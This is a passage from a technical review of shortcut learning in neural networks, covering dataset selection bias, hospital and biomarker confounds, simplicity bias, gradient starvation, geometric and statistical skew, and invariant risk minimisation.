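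Now suppose that a collector draws examples from this ideal source but rejects a share r of those that combine "amazing" with a negative label, and draws again each time. The collector keeps all the positive examples with the word and a share 1 − r of the negative ones. Among the examples with the word that remain, the positive share is

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

Without rejection, an example containing the word has a 50% chance of being positive. This rises to 52.6% when r = 0.1, to 66.7% when r = 0.5, and to 100% when the collector rejects every negative example with the word. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the correlation unchanged. Gardner and colleagues use random rejection to approximate the result of many habits among writers, including a tendency to follow the examples in the instructions.

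A larger dataset makes the bias easier to detect because the observed share varies less. If p is the positive share and n is the number of times the word occurs, the variance of the observed share is p(1 − p)/n, or (1 − r)/(2 − r)² divided by n. The formula printed in *Competency Problems* appears to square (1 − r)/(2 − r)² by mistake, but the paper's significance test uses the standard expression. The test assumes p = 1/2 and divides the observed deviation from 50% by its standard deviation, 1/(2√n).

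Testing 28,000 words at once at the usual threshold would produce many false alarms. The standard correction divides the permitted error rate, here 0.01, by the number of words. A word then counts as biased only if it deviates by at least 4.96 standard deviations. For r = 0.1, the expected deviation reaches this level at about 8,900 occurrences.

| Occurrences of the word | Standard deviation due to chance | Deviation due to selection, r = 0.1 | Ratio |
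|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.6 points | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.6 points | 1.7 |
| 9,000 | 0.5 points | 2.6 points | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 2.6 points | 52.6 |

With 9,000 occurrences, the test has about an even chance of detecting the bias, and with 16,000 it has about a 95% chance. The number required grows roughly with 1/r², so a bias of r = 0.01 would need nearly a million occurrences. An ordinary held-out test set of any size would not reveal the problem, because its examples went through the same selection.

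Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, a dataset for the sentence-pair task that Sagawa and colleagues also used, and found a very large number of biased words. Some, such as "nobody", almost always appeared with one label. Others, including "for", "to" and "near", were common words with a slight bias.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether a language model trained on SNLI had picked up these biases by giving it single words in place of sentence pairs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it and the 50 least associated. The model assigned the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the most associated words. The difference was only 2.2 points for a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, although the model itself was also different. Single words are unnatural inputs, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge,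 and the model may treat the same words differently within a sentence.

### Which correlations should be removed

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing a dataset until no word correlates with a label would remove too little and, taken further, too much. Such balancing is the obvious remedy if every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. Their first example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could still memorise the pairs and then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

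Balancing pairs of words as well can remove what the model is supposed to learn, because some rules depend on pairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example of the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. Neither digit alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it, so balancing the pairs would leave nothing to learn. In general, if a collector balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, the texts no longer carry any information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the misleading correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

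They also doubt that developers should want such a dataset. People rely on default assumptions when context is missing, for example that someone who receives a gift will be pleased. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand language less well.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of correlation that the test treats alike. In a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive label. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" exists only because these reviewers happen to like pizza, and it could easily disappear among other reviewers. The correlation with "amazing" comes partly from the word's meaning, so it would fail only under a more extreme change, such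 as a shift in that meaning.

Eisenstein shows with a small artificial grammar that both kinds produce a measurable correlation. Eliminating every correlation would require equal numbers of negated and plain statements under both labels, and no link between topic and sentiment. Larger grammars would add further conditions, so real text will almost never satisfy them all. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it, since adding "not" to a sentence changes its sentiment even in the perfectly balanced grammar. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that most correlated features in language tasks do affect the label.

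This reply refutes the claim that every correlation with a single word is spurious, but it does not affect the rejection model. A collector's habits can add a bias to a meaningless word or exaggerate the weight of a meaningful one, and more data will not reduce either effect. The significance test can find candidate correlations, but someone who understands the task has to decide which would mislead a model in use.

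Editing existing examples is less drastic than balancing everything. Gardner and colleagues prove that, in their model, small edits produce unbiased examples if they reverse the label half the time. In one set of yes-or-no questions they examined, edits reversed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the word biases disappeared after editing. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the biases were about as widespread as before. The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which human editing cannot achieve, so Gardner and colleagues offer the result as a guideline.

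### Hospital identity in chest X-rays

Medical data show the same process on a larger scale, because hospitals differ in which patients they treat. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept images from a network of hospitals in Indiana for external testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 X-rays in total. The share of images labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

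The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking each image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate gave 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test images. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the same images but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The combined score was also higher than the network's score on either source alone (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH). This is because in roughly 73% of the pairs in the combined test, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from the NIH. Identifying the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly, but it doesn't help compare two patients from the same hospital.

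Differences in patients, equipment or labelling between the hospitals could also explain some of the drop in Indiana. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from the NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each source.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
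|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the imbalance grew, the internal score rose and the gap between it and the external score widened. This is strong evidence that selection caused the gap, because the researchers changed only which patients they included. The size of the external decline is less certain, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error for the individual external scores overlap.

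A network trained to recognise where an image came from identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One visible clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the corner would not have solved the problem, since most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source without the token. Differences in image processing or compression may explain this.

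Training on data from a single hospital does not necessarily remove misleading correlations either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards with portable scanners from those taken in the emergency department with perfect accuracy, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers realised only afterwards. Zech and colleagues also warn of cues that exist at every hospital. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors inserted as treatment. A network that detects the tube could pass a test at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

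### Correlated biomarkers in cancer

Some misleading correlations come from the disease itself. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026), Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined networks that use microscope images to predict a tumour's biomarkers, molecular properties that guide treatment. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, according to the University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

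One of the biomarkers was a mutation in the BRAF gene, which often occurs together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict the mutation fairly well by recognising the instability, but it will be wrong about patients who have only one of the two. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* reports that performance often depended on related biomarkers, on the tumour's grade (how abnormal it looks under the microscope) or on its total number of mutations.

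The researchers tested for this by measuring accuracy within groups of similar patients, such as those whose tumours all had the instability. Accuracy fell substantially, as expected if the networks had been using the feature that no longer varied. For some biomarkers, the networks' accuracy was just over 80%, while tumour grade alone gave about 75%. The networks therefore added little to what pathologists already record, though this comparison does not prove that they relied on grade.

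Better sampling of hospitals would not remove this correlation, because the two biomarkers really occur together in patients. The correlation may be good enough for choosing which samples to send for a molecular test, but it is a poor basis for treating a patient whose biomarkers do not follow the usual pattern.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A pathologist can check for a feature such as tumour grade, but some predictive cues are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain such cues to their labels. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures in ten classes, and altered each training picture, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network assigned it to a different class. They then gave the picture that class as its new label. To a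 person, the resulting dataset looked completely mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example.

They trained a new network on this dataset alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. When they picked the new classes at random, it scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they always assigned each picture the class after its own on the list, so its visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still scored 43.7%.

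The network could have learned to classify the normal photographs only from the slight alterations, so similar patterns must occur naturally in photographs and predict their classes. They also predict the classes of held-out photographs, so the correlation is not due to chance. A network trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way can therefore use both visible shapes and invisible patterns, and the labels alone do not favour the shapes.

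## Second view: training favours the feature that is easiest to learn

When a visible shape and an invisible pattern both predict the labels, a network could learn to use either. On the second view, the training procedure determines which one it uses. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights, learns some features sooner than others. Once an easy feature has reduced the loss, further training does little to make the network learn a harder one. Sparse sampling only makes it possible for a network to learn a wrong rule. If developers also knew which features training favours, they could predict which wrong rule to expect, even when the data contain exceptions to it.

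### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it with a definition of "simple" that did not depend on what networks learn. They built inputs from separate numerical features and counted a feature as simpler if a rule needed fewer linear pieces to get the best possible accuracy from it. A linear feature is above zero for one class and below zero for the other, so one cut-off is enough. In a five-slab feature, the two classes alternate across five bands of values, so a rule needs four cut-offs.

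In one dataset, each input had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly by itself. After training, the experimenters shuffled the values of chosen features among the test examples, which broke their link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once had no effect on the predictions. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks (which process an input as a sequence). The networks could learn the slab features when the experimenters left out the linear one, reaching 100% accuracy with the same number of training examples.

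Shah and colleagues repeated the test with pictures, placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. Yet one of the four designs told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

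In another dataset, the simple feature was also the less reliable one. A noisy linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-slab features allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on held-out examples. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not improve this accuracy. The bias reduced even in-distribution accuracy here, so the networks were not choosing at random between equally good rules.

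Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many irrelevant ones. The network puts more weight on the linear feature than on the slab feature, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. This holds even if the gap between the classes is much narrower along the linear feature, which makes it easier for small disturbances to push an example across the gap.

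Photographs are harder to analyse in this way. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies used partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one for networks with a single hidden layer. Without a measure of simplicity that applies to natural images, the argument can become circular, since anyone can call a feature easy after seeing a network learn it. Networks also neglect harder features less completely when the images are more realistic. For example, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds used the bird as well as the background.

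### Gradient starvation

One explanation for the neglect is gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Lajoie and colleagues developed the idea for cross-entropy loss.

Suppose there are two labels, and let m be the network's score in favour of the correct one, with a negative value if the network is wrong. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's pull on the weights is proportional to

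1/(1 + e^m)

This factor is 0.5 when m = 0, 0.12 when m = 2 and 0.007 when m = 5. If a network uses the grass to classify a photograph of a cow with m = 5, the photograph has about one seventy-fifth of the influence on the weights that it had at m = 0, so the network learns little from it about the shape of cows.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated this with two crescent-shaped classes of points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard methods against overfitting all failed to restore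 the curved boundary.

In their formal definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its weights.

If starvation causes the failure, preventing it during training should help even when the data stay the same. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on the square of the network's output scores. This keeps the scores small, so examples still influence training after the network has classified them using the easy feature. On the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, the change raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Some of the improvement may not come from better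 learning of hair colour, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for blond and dark hair, which could have made the network more likely to predict "blond" in general.

Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy from shape was 75%. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network scored 23.7% on the test images with ordinary training and 68.4% with the new penalty, although the experimenters used the test conditions to choose the settings. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%. The network trained with the penalty had therefore learned the colour too, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape could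 outweigh them. Because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, a learner with no preference for easy features would also have followed the colour whenever the two disagreed. This failure can therefore be explained without gradient starvation.

### Geometric skew

In these experiments, the task is difficult because the intended feature is either noisy or more complex than the spurious one. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why training goes wrong even without these difficulties. In the tasks it analyses, a linear rule can predict the label perfectly from the intended features, while the spurious feature takes only two values and does not always match the label.

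They study the largest-margin classifier. A linear rule gives each example a score, the weighted sum of its features plus a constant. The margin is that score, with its sign flipped when the correct label is negative. Among the rules that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the largest-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When a linear rule can separate the data, gradient descent on the usual loss slowly approaches this classifier.

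In the simplest case, the intended feature and the cue each take the value +1 or −1. The training examples lie at the four corners of a square, most at the two corners where cue and label agree. The largest-margin classifier does not use the cue at all, however few examples lie at the other two corners, so a correlation between cue and label is not enough on its own to make it use the cue.

Nagarajan and colleagues found that with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, unlike with the square, fitting more examples takes a larger weight norm. They do not explain this, but suspect that larger samples include more of the rare and difficult cases. Let ‖w_all‖ be the norm needed to fit all the training examples using only the intended features, and ‖w_min‖ the norm needed to fit only the minority group. When the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖. They call this gap a geometric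 skew.

Comparing two ways to fit the data shows that the skew makes a network more likely to rely on the cue. The cue again takes the values +1 and −1.

1. A rule that ignores the cue needs a norm of ‖w_all‖.
2. Another rule gives the cue a weight of 1. Each majority example then gets a margin of 1 from the cue alone. For minority examples the cue counts against the correct label, so the intended features must contribute 2, which takes weights of norm 2‖w_min‖. The total norm is √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²).
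3. Let w_sp be the weight that the largest-margin classifier gives to the cue. If w_sp is below 1, the intended features must contribute at least 1 − w_sp for every example. That takes a norm of at least (1 − w_sp)‖w_all‖.
4. The largest-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all, so it cannot exceed the total in step 2. Therefore (1 − w_sp)‖w_all‖ ≤ √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²).

Suppose ‖w_all‖ is 100 and ‖w_min‖ is 4. The rule in step 2 has a norm of only 8.1, and the inequality gives w_sp ≥ 0.92. Step 2 assumes that the weights chosen for the minority do not push any majority example towards the wrong label. In the experiments, this extra condition hardly changed the norm.

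Nagarajan and colleagues state their main theorem in a looser form:

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

For the same ratio of 0.04, the square root is 0.2, and by the lower bound the weight on the cue is at least 0.6. Flipping the cue then lowers an example's margin by at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so a margin of 1 becomes −0.2 or less and the example gets the wrong label. If the ratio is 0.8, the upper bound limits the weight to at most 0.25, and a flipped cue lowers a margin of 1 to no less than 0.5. The lower bound holds only under certain conditions, chiefly that the cue is not too faint and that the data are not too easy to fit without it.

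One test used records of people's height, weight and habits to predict obesity. The researchers selected 581 training records in which use of public transport matched the label and 10 in which it did not. The largest-margin classifier scored 99.5% on test records where the match held and 57.2% where it failed. On the original data, in which public transport had little connection with obesity, the same kind of classifier made no errors.

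The argument also applies to some failures without an obvious cue. In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in training pictures that were nearly all bluish, with only about 20 greenish ones. Colour had no connection with the label, but accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two colour channels, which is a copy of the image at nearly full strength in a bluish picture and a negative of it in a greenish one. A rule that uses this difference therefore works for most training pictures and misleads on the rest. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so the explanation extends it informally to deep networks like this one.

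### Statistical skew

Training would reach the largest-margin classifier only if it continued forever. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier trained for a long time on the four corners of the square still relied on the cue, even though the largest-margin classifier for those points ignores it.

The cause lies in the first steps of training, when every example pulls on the weights with equal strength. If a share p of the examples belongs to the majority, the average pull is 1 on the intended feature's weight and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on the cue's weight. When p is 0.95, the first step therefore raises the cue's weight nine tenths as much as the intended feature's. The minority examples later pull the other way, but by then the network classifies most examples confidently and all the pulls have become small. The cue's share of the score falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where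 t is the training time, so halving its share at time t requires training until time t².

For the exponential loss e^(−m), which is close to cross-entropy when m is large, the square has an exact solution. Starting from zero weights, the majority margin after time t is ln(1 + 2pt) and the minority margin is ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). The cue's weight is half the difference between these margins, and the intended feature's weight is half their sum. The table gives the cue's weight divided by the intended feature's weight.

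| Training time t | 95% majority | 60% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.01 |

All these ratios are below 1, so in this example the intended feature always outweighs the cue, and even the minority examples get the right label. A cue that is stronger in use than in training could reverse the decision. After a million units of time with a 95% majority, it would need to be about nine times as strong.

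The researchers isolated this effect in deep networks by creating a statistical skew without a geometric one. They took 30,000 handwritten digits and made two copies of each, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. In this control set of 60,000 images, cue and label were uncorrelated. They then repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000. The repeated images put no new constraints on the weights, so the largest-margin classifier stayed the same. Nevertheless, a fully connected network trained on the larger set was more easily misled when the cue changed than one trained on the control set. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with a coloured line as the cue gave the same result, although in that experiment even the control network was not completely robust. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect a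 further cause specific to neural networks.

The experiment is strong evidence for the second view because both training sets contained the same distinct images and differed only in how often some of them appeared. The sequence also resembles the one in Waterbirds, where the network relied almost entirely on the background at first and less after full training. Showing the minority examples more often would remove a statistical skew but not a geometric one, because repeating examples does not change the largest-margin classifier.

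### A proof for a nonlinear task

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how a network comes to neglect a feature that it would have to build from several inputs. Linear classifiers cannot show this. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights after each batch of examples.

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two numbers, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the cue, which matches the label except in a fraction λ < 1/2 of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer, and training adjusts both layers of weights.

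LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training into phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that every unit begins to push the answer in the direction of the cue.
- The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The XOR component grows at a similar rate in proportion to its size, but it starts far behind. The cue correlates with the label by itself and gets a consistent push from the first step. The two XOR inputs do not, and the corresponding push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's answers follow the cue.
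- In the last phase, which takes up most of the training, the majority examples have large margins and little pull. Growth of the cue slows, but it continues, and the XOR component stays very small.

Their theorem covers extreme correlation, in which the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, with about as many examples as would be enough for the same network to learn XOR without the cue. The examples therefore contained enough information to learn the right rule, but the easier rule prevented the network from learning it.

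When the minority share is constant, as in Waterbirds, the evidence is weaker but more encouraging. In simulations with d = 100, the cue's weights grew and then shrank, and some hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps. With a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The cue remained in a separate set of units, and this separation may help explain why retraining only the last layer can repair some networks.

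LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single unit, ignoring several interactions. Once the cue has settled, the XOR component grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

and eventually overtakes it for any constant λ below one half. If the XOR component starts at 0.01, their formula gives a crossing time of about 13 units with a 10% minority, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%. If full networks behave similarly, some shortcuts are a stage of training and not its final result, though with rare exceptions the stage could outlast any practical training run.

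### Texture and shape in image networks

The best-known claim about photographs is that networks find texture easier to learn than shape. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues edited images to combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, then asked people and convolutional networks to name the result. People mostly named the object by its shape, while the networks mostly classified it by its texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have an inherent texture bias.

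Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the design of that experiment. The texture in the mixed images also carried colour and pieces of outline, and it took up more area than the shape because it covered the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. More basically, a forced choice between two conflicting cues reveals which is more prominent in the picture, but does not measure how much a network depends on either in normal use.

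They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. Their main comparison used 20 human participants and 50 images from each of 16 categories. To remove texture, they applied a smoothing filter that kept edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape.

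A standard 50-layer network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, 83% without overall shape and only 28% without local shape. Local shape also mattered most to people, but they kept 76% of their accuracy without it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and are not inherently biased towards texture.

The comparison was slightly uneven because, by the experimenters' own measurements, the texture filter left about 52% of the texture information, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape information. The 80% figure may therefore understate how much a network depends on texture. The choice of images may also have affected the result, since the experimenters mostly picked those that a 50-layer network had classified most confidently. Their criticisms of the 2019 experiment are still convincing, and both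 studies are compatible with networks relying more on small local details than on the outline of the whole object.

The preference also varies with the training. The same 50-layer design kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape when trained with a modern recipe, and a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. Several other recent designs still depended heavily on local shape. Outside ordinary photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for satellite and aerial images, so what is easy to learn depends on the data as well as the network.

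### The benefits of a preference for simple rules

One objection to the second view is that networks need this bias towards simple rules, because a rule chosen at random from those that fit the training data would fail even on new images from the same source. Many researchers think this bias is why large networks generalise at all. Pezeshki and colleagues partly agree, conjecturing that gradient starvation protects networks from overfitting by keeping them from learning weak features that fit only the training examples.

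The objection is correct, but it explains only in-distribution success. A simple rule that fits many examples will probably hold for more examples from the same source. This reasoning doesn't favour the intended rule over a shortcut, since both hold throughout that source. Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Following the arrows is much simpler than learning chess and works on every page, including pages the learner has not seen. The book also contains the information needed to learn chess. In their opinion, the fault lies in failing to learn it, and learning the arrows as well would do no harm.

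The benefit is not guaranteed even on familiar data, since some networks relied on a 95% feature when a better one was available. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports a related harm in balanced datasets without obvious shortcuts. The preference for simple rules can widen the accuracy gap between groups of examples when one group is more complex for the network than another.

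The objection rules out removing the preference, because nothing would then lead networks to generalise. Developers would instead have to change which features are easy to learn, so that the intended one is easier, or make the network keep learning after it has found the first good predictor.

### Architecture and optimiser

Architecture can change which feature is easiest to learn. In the stars and moons example, a convolutional network avoided the location rule that a fully connected one learned. But changing the architecture helps only if the new one happens to favour the intended feature. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, every architecture relied on the simplest feature, and switching optimisers made no difference. Two common ways to improve robustness, combining the answers of several independently trained networks and training on deliberately disturbed inputs, still produced models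 that used none of the complex features.

An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares three optimisers on small networks with one hidden layer. Momentum SGD adds a running average of earlier steps to each new one. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and Muon evens out the size of the update across directions in a layer.

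In one of their tasks, each example's label depended on one of three pairs of hidden factors, which applied to 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples. The inputs also contained random background and a simple cue that predicted the label in training but not in the test. Muon beat momentum SGD by only about 1 point overall but by 12 points on the rarest pair. The researchers then kept the background inputs but fixed the weights attached to them at their random starting values.

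| Accuracy on the rarest pair | Momentum SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Background weights fixed | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

All three optimisers improved, and Muon's lead disappeared, so its advantage had depended on letting the background weights adapt rather than on a general ability to learn rare rules. In a second task with many irrelevant inputs, all 20 optimiser configurations tested scored close to 50% on the hardest examples. Holding the weights from the irrelevant inputs fixed raised momentum SGD, Adam and Muon to between 68% and 71%. Removing those inputs after training did not help, so the damage had occurred during training.

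No optimiser was best on every task. Zhang and Liu also tested strict parity, which extends XOR to more factors. The label is the product of k hidden signs, and knowing fewer than k of them gives no information about it. With ten factors, momentum SGD scored 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%, the reverse of their order on the rare pair. With thirteen or more factors, all three scored close to chance, although the best possible accuracy was still above 90%. These are small artificial tasks, and the differences may not be the same size in large networks.

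Batch size may also affect which feature a network learns. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours the correct feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it. Their theory assumes that the network already contains two separate parts, one for the shortcut and one for the correct feature, so it does not explain how the correct feature emerges.

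The XOR theorem is only weak evidence against this. It proves that SGD learns the shortcut, but it requires batches much larger than the number of inputs, and at that size the randomness is slight. The networks that relied on a 95% feature are a more direct counterexample, because Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search and found no setting that made the networks use the better features. Small batches may change how much a network relies on each feature when it is already learning both, but they do not reliably make it learn the harder one.

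## Third view: minimising average error cannot separate stable from unstable correlations

Momentum SGD, Adam and Muon take different steps, but all three are used to reduce the average error over the training examples. On the third view, this shared objective is the problem. A correlation that is equally strong in every hospital can have the same average strength in the pooled data as one that varies between hospitals, and minimising average error then does not favour the stable one.

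Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made this case with photographs of cows. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% of those in another. The difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. If a developer mixes the two collections in equal parts, this difference disappears and only the average, 85%, remains.

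Developers routinely mix data in this way because the theory behind ERM assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for instance, came from different writers working under different conditions. The dataset's makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that nature does not shuffle data this way, and that shuffling destroys the evidence of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

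### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which a learner must predict a number Y from two others:

X₁ = noise of variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y, X₂ is an effect of Y, and σ² varies between environments. Least squares, the usual form of ERM for predicting numbers, minimises average squared error. In a single environment, it gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). Each input is an estimate of Y, and the less noisy estimate gets more weight. The weight on X₂ therefore rises from 0.09 when σ² is 0.1 to 0.91 when σ² is 10. If the learner uses X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in every environment.

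Now suppose half the training data come from an environment with σ² = 10 and half from one with σ² = 20. Least squares on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 0.94 and X₁ a weight of 0.06.

| Rule | Squared error, σ² = 10 | Squared error, σ² = 20 | Squared error in a new environment, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| X₁ alone | 10 | 20 | 0.1 |

The pooled rule does far better than X₁ alone on the training data, and would also do so on an in-distribution test. In the new environment, however, its error is almost nine times that of X₁ alone, and it does much worse if the link between Y and X₂ breaks. If a faulty instrument fixed X₂ at one million, for example, the pooled rule would be wrong by more than 900,000, while X₁ alone would be unaffected. X₁ alone is the only rule of this kind whose error stays bounded whatever happens to X₂. But its error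 in the training environments is 10 to 20 times higher, so it is worth using only if the link may really break.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the training objective that Arjovsky and colleagues propose instead. It treats a network as two parts, a representation Φ that turns the input into features and a classifier w that turns the features into an answer. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is:

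minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

A developer who trained a separate classifier on these features in each environment could get the same classifier every time. This would normally not be possible with features whose relation to the label varies between environments.

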